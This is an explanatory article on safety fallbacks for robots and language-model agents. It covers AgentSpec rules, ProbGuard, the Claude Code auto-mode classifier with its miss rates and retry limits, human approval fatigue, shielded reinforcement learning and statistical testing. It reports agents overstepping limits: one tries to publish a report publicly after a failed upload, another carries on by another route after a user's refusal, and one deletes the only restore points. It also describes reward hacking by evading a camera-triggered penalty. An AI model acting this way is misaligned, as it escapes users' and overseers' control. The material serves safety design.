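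When a whole fleet has stopped, the operators have to decide in what order to restart it. Cars that block an ambulance or a junction should move first, even if they have waited less time. The operators also have to consider what caused the stop, because a restarted car may stop again if the cause remains. In the San Francisco outage there were far more long stops than cars, so many cars must have stopped, driven on and stopped again. An operator's answer got a car across one junction where the traffic lights were out, but the lights at the next were usually out too. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves.

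## Stopping a software agent or asking its user

A program can wait for its user much as a stopped robotaxi waits for an operator. The user of a language-model agent describes a task in ordinary language, and the model carries it out by running commands, editing files or calling services such as a bank's payment system. The model may misread the request or delete the wrong files, so developers put a checker between the model and its tools.

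The checker is a post-shield. It examines each action the agent proposes and can allow, block or replace it, end the task, or ask the user. It usually can't fall back on the safest action, because finding that action requires a risk value for every available action, and nobody can list everything an agent might type into a command line.

*Soteria* (2026) comes closer to a pre-shield by holding the agent to a verified plan. If the agent tries a step out of turn, the system blocks the step and returns an error that lists the available actions. In one example, the agent tried to skip a required check during a cancellation and corrected itself after receiving the list. If a tool's result breaks the guarantee in that tool's description, the system ends the run, because the plan relied on the description.

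### Rules in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing a checker's rules. Each rule names a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. Their first example concerns an agent that can send money:

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforce: ask the user.

The response applies only if every condition is true. A rule can also start when the surroundings change, for example when a car detects a pedestrian, or when the agent reports that it has finished. The designer can choose from four responses:

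- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` shows the user the action and lets them permit it or end the task.
- `invoke_action` runs an action fixed in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the language model which rule it was about to break and has it choose again.

A rule may list several responses in order, so a designer can have the program clean up a half-finished step before it stops.

The researchers tested the rules on three kinds of agent. One was a coding agent, which they gave 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches these results only if we exclude two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the relevant flaw. In another category, the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs that can leak secrets through side effects such as timing.

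The researchers played the role of the user asked to approve the flagged programs. They analysed what each program would do, allowed the 58 they judged harmless and blocked the rest. A real user in the middle of a project is unlikely to be that thorough.

On a household robot, the rules stopped every dangerous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. It ends the task if the robot is about to pour liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. In eight driving scenarios, the car obeyed the law every time. But the driving rules came from earlier work on the same scenarios, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would work in new ones.

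Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules flagged 87% of the risky programs it had not seen, but some of the rules were crude. One banned pouring altogether, which would keep the robot from watering a houseplant. Another made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, the kind of braking that injured robotaxi test drivers.

Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical coding run took about 25 seconds. Asking the user adds a delay that depends on how quickly the user answers.

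### Predicting a violation before it happens

Some dangers arise from a series of individually harmless steps. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove is fine, and so is fetching a parcel, but doing both can start a fire.

ProbGuard estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its present state onwards and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. For the household tasks, it turns the counts into probabilities like this:

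P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of times state j followed state i, n_i is the number of times any state followed i, and k_i is the number of states that could follow i. The added 1 gives an event that never occurred in the records a nonzero probability. If the agent has left a state ten times and one of the three possible next states is a fire that has never happened, the estimated probability of fire is 1/13, or about 8%.

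ProbGuard's estimate assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded runs, whereas a shield's risk value assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. A low estimate from ProbGuard therefore means that the agent should change course, but it doesn't mean that any particular action would help.

The researchers tried two responses on a simulated household robot. One ended the task, and the other added a warning to the model's instructions and let it continue. In the table, a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the unsafe and completed runs, assuming no run counts as both. The first row is consistent with that assumption.

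| Response | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 22% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38% |

Warning the agent worked better on both measures than stopping it at θ = 0.5. But the agent can ignore a warning, and one run in seven still ended badly. The strictest stop prevented most of these failures by ending nearly nine in ten runs before the task was finished.

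Stopping an agent partway through a task can be unsafe. If the monitor halts the agent in the hallway while the stove is on, the stove is left unattended. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun mention better responses, such as returning to the kitchen, switching off the stove remotely or asking a person for help.

Earlier warnings also bring more false alarms. In a driving simulator, the monitor raised no false alarms at θ = 0.3, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, with three of the seven under a second. At θ = 0.7 it gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but raised an alarm on every safe drive. The researchers learned each model from only 30 runs. By their analysis, a statistical guarantee would require at least 185 runs in the driving scenarios and 530 in the household tasks.

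### A database move interrupted halfway

An agent might have to move a shop's customer records to a new server. It copies the records, checks the copy against the original, and then deletes the original. Until the move is over, the shop's website keeps reading the old records, and nobody can change them or place an order.

| When the agent stops | Old records | New records | What should happen next |
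|---|---|---|---|
| During copying | Complete | Partial | Discard the partial copy and start again |
| After copying | Complete | Unverified | Verify the copy |
| After verifying | Complete | Complete | Confirm that nothing has changed, then delete |
| During deletion | Partial | Complete | Finish deleting and switch the website over, or copy the records back |
| After deletion | None | Complete, if the verification was right | Switch the website over |

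The first three stops lose no records, but the shop can't take orders until someone deals with the stop. If an employee unlocks the website, the old records change and the copy goes out of date. An agent that later resumes from its note "copy verified" would delete the new orders.

Stopping the agent during deletion is worse, because the website is still running on the old server and some of its customer records are gone. The agent should finish the job or reverse it, but a checker that can only halt the agent can do neither.

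*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites two results on which rules a monitor can enforce. Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a run enforces exactly the safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2005 that a monitor that can also suppress and insert actions enforces more. A stop is enough to enforce "Never delete unverified records", but the monitor must be able to act to enforce "Finish every deletion you start", because that rule requires something to happen.

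A designer can also remove the dangerous state by making the deletion a single transaction. Many databases support transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. An interruption would then leave the old records either all intact or all deleted. The checker should decide just before the transaction starts, while both copies exist.

### Checkpoints, undo and actions that cannot be undone

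A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. It serves as a backup plan only if someone made it before the risky step, it covers everything the step can change, and the agent can't destroy it.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe how an agent could fail the last of these conditions. The agent has to keep a database's disks less than 80% full and finds a backup volume at 95%. It decides to clear a folder called "active", which it takes to mean backups in progress, but the folder holds the only restore points in use. An ordinary permission check allows the command because it is correctly written and the agent has permission to delete files there. A checker that treats deletions as reversible whenever a backup exists would make the same mistake.

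Restoring a checkpoint also discards the changes made since. If the shop made its checkpoint at noon and restores it at three, it loses three hours of orders unless it kept a separate log of them.

Some actions affect people or systems that no checkpoint covers. The shop can refund a mistaken payment, send a correction after a wrong email and replace a leaked password, but it can't make the recipient forget the email or be sure that nobody used the password. Stopping the agent after such an action is too late to prevent these effects, so the check has to happen before the action.

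The same command can belong to either group. Discarding the changes in a project folder is harmless if there are none, but irreversible if the folder holds a day's unsaved work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, now checks which case applies before it decides about such a command.

### When Claude Code stops and asks

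Claude Code originally asked its user before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this mode in detail.

Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check, because the user can review the edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether the user authorised them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A quick first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those.

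The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. They let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

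When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer alternative. Blocking need not prevent much useful work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checking each action before it runs can even increase the number of tasks an agent completes, when the blocked actions would have silently corrupted data the tasks depended on.

When an agent's first attempt fails, its next may be worse. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. A classifier blocked the publication, and the system asked the user what to do.

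After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. The limit is needed because the chance of a missed dangerous action grows with each retry, as in Wan and colleagues' analysis. If the classifier independently misses 17% of dangerous actions, it has about a 43% chance of missing at least one of three. A limit of two would lower this to 31%. If false blocks were also independent, two in a row would be very rare, but a legitimate task that needs an unusual command may cause several.

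If no user is present, the system ends the process. Ending it during the database move could leave a table half-deleted. Anyone who runs an agent unattended therefore needs a recovery program that can finish or reverse the interrupted step without the agent.

He and Yu propose asking more checkers before asking a person. Several language models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, vote on each change, and riskier changes, including those that are harder to reverse, require more agreement. On invented scenarios, this lowered the share of unsafe changes approved from 18.5% with a single checker to 0.3%, and added a median of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds. The safety figures exclude the ambiguous scenarios, where a fallback would matter most.

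### Whether people read the prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do read some things, but they can reject a plan for many reasons other than danger.

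Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor had them work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

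The decline supports the claim that frequent prompts make people careless, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Repetition within a session can't be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, since 83% approved it even early on. The testers were also in a test environment, where losing a file did them no harm, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

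Part of the problem may be that people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched the prompts off or approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative; for example, it showed a command that runs a script but not what the script would do to the files.

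People do much better when harmful requests are common and the prompts are in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second left the decisions to a model, and the third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

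The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave the weakest protection. By our calculation from the published figures, participants who set these rules stopped about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for those who approved each action separately and 54% for the model. The rule-setting participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved by hand 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

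So fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. The three designs differed in several ways, so we can't tell why the third group approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that things were already under control.

Habits also form over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general drop in standards probably doesn't explain the rise. Some of the extra approvals may still be deserved, because reviewers can learn what an agent does well.

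### Using the user's attention well

The figures from Claude Code allow a rough comparison between asking the user and relying on the second stage of the classifier. The first stage alone catches 93.4% of the overreaching actions but also flags 8.5% of the harmless ones. Prompting the user at every flag would produce 85 unnecessary prompts per 1,000 harmless actions, compared with 4 unnecessary blocks using the second stage. To match the second stage's 83% detection rate, the user would have to refuse at least 89% (0.83 / 0.934) of the dangerous actions shown. The testers refused 13.6%. The two sets of dangerous actions differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference in rates.

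The user is still needed. Anthropic itself says that automatic checks should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. The user may also be the only one who knows what the request meant, such as whether "clean up old branches" included the copies on a shared server. Designers should reserve user prompts for such questions and for actions that nobody can undo.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, and that irreversible actions require an extra confirmation. One practitioner in the study refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit. To make refusals clearer, a prompt could let the user refuse either the single command or the whole purpose behind it.

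In the database move, the agent should ask the user after verifying the new copy and before deleting the old records. It should tell the user that it is about to delete the old customer records permanently, that all of them match the new copy, and when it last checked. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should keep both copies. If an answer arrives the next morning, the agent should verify the copies again before acting on it.

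## Training with the fallback and testing the whole system

A controller that trains with a shield also learns from the shield's interventions. Suppose the delivery drone in cell 4A chooses to fly east, into a building. A post-shield sends it north instead, and the drone reaches 4B and receives a reward of 1. The learning algorithm has to record which action earned that reward.

### Crediting a replaced action

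*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action the shield carried out, which here is flying north. Many algorithms keep an estimate of each action's value and move it part of the way towards the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

If the algorithm instead credits east, with α = 0.5 and an initial estimate of 0, the estimate for east rises to 0.5 after one replacement and 0.75 after two. This is accurate while the shield is on, because choosing east takes the drone to 4B, but with the shield off the same choice takes it into the building.

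Alshiekh and colleagues assign the reward to the executed action. For the rejected action, the agent can record either a punishment or the same reward. They warn that the shield has to stay on after training either way, because even a punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids the unsafe action.

Experiments complicate the advice to credit the executed action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods, which would record the drone's step like this:

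| Method | What the algorithm records |
|---|---|
| Chosen action | East earned 1 |
| Chosen action with a penalty | East earned 1 minus the penalty |
| Executed action | North earned 1 |
| Both | East earned 1 minus the penalty, and north earned 1 |

Their main test was a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position despite random disturbances. They trained it with five learning algorithms, ten times each. On average, recording the agent's chosen action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped when the shield picked the safe action closest to the agent's choice, but it made learning worse when the shield picked a safe action at random.

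The harm was most noticeable with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. On-policy algorithms assume that the current policy chose the actions they learn from, but the policy may almost never choose the action that a random replacement selects. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where it works, and crediting the executed action only when the algorithm is off-policy and so can learn from actions that another policy chose. They tested only two small balancing tasks, so the ranking may differ on a larger machine.

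A pre-shield mostly avoids the problem because the agent itself picks from the permitted list. The problem returns when the list is empty and a backup controller takes 20 steps to land the drone. The designer can then treat the whole landing as the result of the last action the agent chose, so the agent can learn which choices lead to a forced landing without learning from the controller's actions.

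The fallback should also behave consistently during training. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a learning algorithm that would settle on a policy without a shield also does so with one if the shield's corrections don't change over time. A shield that updates its model as it runs doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a human who responds differently from day to day.

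### Controllers that depend on the shield

A shield that only blocks actions can keep the agent from learning about the danger, because the agent never experiences a crash. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with neural-network agents in their two-player Snake game. They trained one agent without a shield and one with a shield that only blocked actions. They trained two more with what they call informed shields, one strict (λ = 0.01) and one permissive (λ = 0.5), which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action.

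All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. After 270,000 training steps, the researchers had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield and another 1,000 with a strict one. These are the results for agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks:

| Training | Average reward without shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 913 |
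| Shield that only blocks | 39.06 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed, λ = 0.01 | 60.28 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed, λ = 0.5 | 45.05 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the differences in the agents' performance were small enough that they could be due to chance. Without it, the agent that had trained alone was clearly the best. The penalties helped the other agents somewhat but didn't make up for the missing experience.

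The researchers suggest that a penalty for a blocked action can be hard to learn from because the collision that the block prevents may be several moves away. An unshielded agent receives its penalty when it collides. The shielded agents had also learned to win by cutting off the other snake, which means moving close to it and is reasonable only while something else prevents collisions.

The table seems to describe one trained agent per method, so another round of training could change the ranking of the three shielded agents. But the researchers found the same advantage for unshielded training with a second, more cautious type of agent on a different map.

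If the shield's computer crashes, the main controller may be at its most dangerous, because it has learned to rely on a check that no longer happens. The system should then switch to the backup controller instead of letting the main controller run unsupervised.

The results also suggest that a designer can train the controller at least partly without the shield in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and add the shield before the controller runs a real machine. The Snake agent trained this way won 870 games when it played without the shield and 913 with it. A controller that has to learn on a real machine needs the shield from the start.

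### How large a penalty should be

Penalizing interventions can train a controller to avoid danger, or to do nothing useful. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering by a busy short cut, where it triggers 0.5 interventions on average, and 7 for delivering by a slower, quieter route, where it triggers 0.2. It gets 0 for staying in the depot. With a penalty of c per intervention, the average reward is 10 − 0.5c for the short cut and 7 − 0.2c for the quiet route.

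The robot does best by taking the short cut if c is below 10, taking the quiet route if c is between 10 and 35, and never leaving the depot if c is above 35. A designer who looks only at the number of interventions would consider the robot that stays in the depot the safest of the three.

On a real task, nobody knows in advance which penalty sizes will work, and the useful range may be narrow. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried different penalties on a simulated robot that had to reach the right button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot avoided interventions above all else and its performance collapsed.

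Krasowski and colleagues had good results with a simple constant penalty, but they note that other tasks may need more careful tuning. They also warn of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. For instance, if a camera triggers the intervention, a robot could avoid the penalty by approaching people from outside the camera's view, which would be more dangerous even though it led to fewer interventions.

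Another approach, constrained reinforcement learning, sets a limit on the number of interventions and adjusts the penalty automatically during training. Thumm and colleagues tested this too. In the button task, it greatly reduced wrong button presses, an error the shield didn't prevent. But on a robot arm working near a person, it failed to produce a controller that both did the task well and needed few interventions, even after extensive tuning.

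### Correcting the action earlier

Thumm and colleagues reduced interventions more reliably by correcting actions before they started. In their system, each action the learned controller chooses lasts several time steps. At every step, the shield checks whether the robot could take one more step of the action and still stop safely. If not, the backup controller stops the robot, often abruptly and mid-movement.

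The researchers added a check at the start of each action. It predicts the whole action followed by a stop, and compares the space the robot might occupy with everywhere the obstacles could be by then. If the two overlap, the system changes the action in one of two ways:

- Replacement draws random actions until one passes the check. If none passes within a set number of attempts, the robot carries out a neutral action, such as not moving.
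- Projection keeps the direction of the intended movement but shortens it so that the robot ends up clear of the obstacles. If the robot is already too close to an obstacle, it moves to the nearest clear point.

The original shield still checks every step, so if its model is right, a poor correction causes another stop rather than a collision.

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which a robot arm had to reach a target while a simulated person moved nearby. With the shield alone, the backup controller intervened in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Both kinds of correction, replacement and projection, lowered the rate to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, but projection reduced it slightly.

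In four simulated tasks with a small wheeled robot, projection again greatly reduced interventions and only slightly reduced performance. Replacement was less effective because it often failed to find an action that passed the safety check. Random replacement works worst in tight spaces, where few actions are safe and the robot most needs a good one. If 30% of all actions are safe, ten random draws all fail about 3% of the time, but if only 2% are safe, they all fail about 82% of the time.

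These results come from simulation, where the wheeled robot's shield used exact obstacle positions that a real shield would have to estimate. The simulated person near the arm followed recorded movements and so didn't react to the robot. The researchers also ran the controllers on a real arm and describe smoother movement and fewer interventions, but they present this in a video and don't give intervention rates.

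The button task also shows that stopping can become unsafe. A button can change from right to wrong while the robot is touching it, so a robot that has stopped on one can break a rule without moving. Thumm and colleagues left the buttons out of the shield's safety requirement for this reason. A designer who relies on stopping should look for similar cases, such as stopping on a level crossing or in the way of a door that closes automatically.

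### What a test has to measure

A low collision rate doesn't show that a system is useful, because a robot that constantly stops also has few collisions. Zhong and colleagues therefore ask for the frequency of fallbacks alongside the collision rate. A complete test needs several more measures, and each is easy to calculate in a misleading way.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
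|---|---|---|
| How often the fallback starts | Fallbacks per operating hour | Counting every replaced action as a fallback |
| How often it was needed | Fallbacks that prevented likely harm, as a share of all fallbacks | Ignoring hazards in which no fallback started |
| How often it fails | Fallbacks that caused harm or didn't reach a safe state, as a share of all fallbacks | Combining necessary and unnecessary fallbacks |
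| How long it lasts | Time from the trigger until normal operation resumes or someone removes the machine | Ending the measurement when the machine stops |
| How often a human responds in time | Responses within the time budget, as a share of all requests | Leaving out requests that nobody answered |
| How much of the task the system completes | Completed tasks, as a share of all tasks started | Leaving out tasks that the fallback ended |

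The second measure is the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the fallback. A tester can estimate it in a simulator by loading the state recorded when the fallback triggered, leaving the main controller in charge, and repeating the run with different random disturbances. If 20 of 100 runs end in a collision, the fallback prevented a risk of about 20%. The estimate depends on how accurate the simulator is, especially its model of how other people react.

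Testers should also run the main controller with the shield off, in simulation only. If the shield intervenes less often, the controller may have improved, or the trigger may now be missing hazards. If the controller also has fewer collisions when it runs alone, it has probably improved.

### When false triggers outweigh the benefit

Suppose a fleet of robots meets ten real hazards in 10,000 hours of work, and each hazard has a 20% chance of causing harm. Without a shield, the expected number of harmful events is 10 × 0.20 = 2.

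The fallback cuts the chance of harm in each hazard to 1%, so the ten hazards cause 0.1 expected harms. But it also starts 1,000 times when there is no hazard, and each unnecessary stop has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, for example because a forklift hits the stationary robot. This adds 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 expected harm, for a total of 1.1. If each unnecessary stop has a 0.2% chance of causing harm instead, the total is 2.1 and the fleet would be safer without the shield.

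In general, the fallback reduces harm only if

H × (p₀ − p₁) > F × q

H is the number of real hazards. p₀ is the chance of harm in each hazard without the fallback, and p₁ is the chance with it. F is the number of false triggers, and q is the chance of harm in each one. In this example, q has to be below 1.9 / 1,000, or 0.19%.

Someone reading the system's log might get a very different impression. The log would list 1,010 fallbacks, about 1,009 of which ended without harm, a success rate of 99.9%. But just ten of those fallbacks responded to a hazard, so the fleet would be only moderately safer than without the shield.

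A perfect stopping manoeuvre would lower the total only from 1.1 to 1.0 if the number of false triggers stayed the same. Cutting the false triggers to 100 would lower it to 0.2. The tenfold reduction that Thumm and colleagues achieved on the robot arm would therefore improve safety more than a better braking system would, if it carried over to these robots.

A designer can also reduce false triggers by making the trigger less sensitive, but it may then miss real hazards. Suppose a less sensitive trigger halves the false triggers to 500 but misses two of the ten hazards:

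| Chance of harm per false trigger | No shield | Sensitive trigger | Less sensitive trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.1% | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.2% | 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 |

The best trigger depends on how dangerous an unnecessary stop is. A robot in an empty corridor can stop whenever there is any doubt about safety, while a car on a motorway needs a more selective trigger or a gentler fallback. The calculation weights all harms equally, so a designer would have to give a death more weight than damage to a robot.

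Finding out which row applies takes a long time in ordinary operation. Even without a shield, the fleet has about a 14% chance of completing 10,000 hours with no harm. The company would need roughly 300,000 hours with the shield, and as many without it, to reliably distinguish a rate of 2 harms per 10,000 hours from a rate of 1.1. It can learn faster by measuring the chances of harm separately, in tests that deliberately start the fallback.

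### Testing fallbacks that rarely start

Testers can set off a fallback by injecting a fault, such as freezing the drone's position reading, shifting it by one cell, delaying the shield's calculation or shutting down the main controller. They should inject the fault where it would really occur and let the system detect it. Starting the fallback by direct command can show that the manoeuvre works, but it doesn't test whether the trigger detects the fault.

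The tester should record how long detection takes, because any delay lengthens the stopping distance. Some tests should also inject a second fault during the fallback, such as a lost radio link while the drone returns to its launch point. The database agent from the previous section needs a similar test, in which the tester ends the program after each step and checks whether the recovery program can finish or reverse the move.

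Other tests should start at the edge of the recoverable region, where the backup controller has the least room for error. For the car that needs 26.25 m to stop from 15 m/s on a dry road, a tester could place a soft obstacle 27 m ahead and trigger the fallback. If the car hits it, the brakes must be weaker or the delay longer than in the model. The same test at 60 m would probably succeed without showing anything about the margin.

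Random testing seldom reaches these states. If one fallback in 1,000 starts near the edge, 3,000 random trials include only about three of them. But edge tests overstate how often the fallback fails in use, so the tester has to weight the results by how often each kind of start occurs. Suppose 2% of fallbacks start near the edge and 5% of those fail, while 0.02% of the others fail. The overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.0002, or about 0.12%, and more than four fifths of the failures come from fallbacks that start near the edge.

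If the fallback involves a human, the tests should include one who never responds, one who responds just after the time budget ends, one who interrupts the manoeuvre halfway and one who gives the wrong command. For remote operators, the tests should also include many machines sending help requests at once. A program can simulate the human in all these tests, because they check what the machine does.

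A test of how often people respond in time has to use real people who don't know when the request will come. If they were waiting for it, the test would miss the slow responses that matter most.

### How many trials are enough

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If a fallback fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

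(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. We need about 300 such trials to show that it is below 1%, the figure for real hazards in the fleet example, and about 1,580 to show that an unnecessary stop causes harm less than 0.19% of the time.

If the fallback fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4,740 trials, rather than 3,000, to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The tester can't discard the failure and start again with the same software. A fallback with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so repeated restarts will eventually produce a clean run.

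The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester runs 30 situations 100 times each, and whether the fallback works depends almost entirely on the situation. The 3,000 runs then provide little more information than 30 trials, and the upper bound is close to 10%. The tester learns more from each run by varying the road surface, load, obstacle positions and fault type than by changing only the simulator's random numbers.

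The bound applies only to the software, hardware and mix of situations tested. If engineers change the brakes or the backup controller, they need new trials of the manoeuvre. If they retrain only the main controller, the earlier trials from each starting state remain valid, but they have to measure again how often the fallback starts and from which states, because the new controller may reach those states more or less often.
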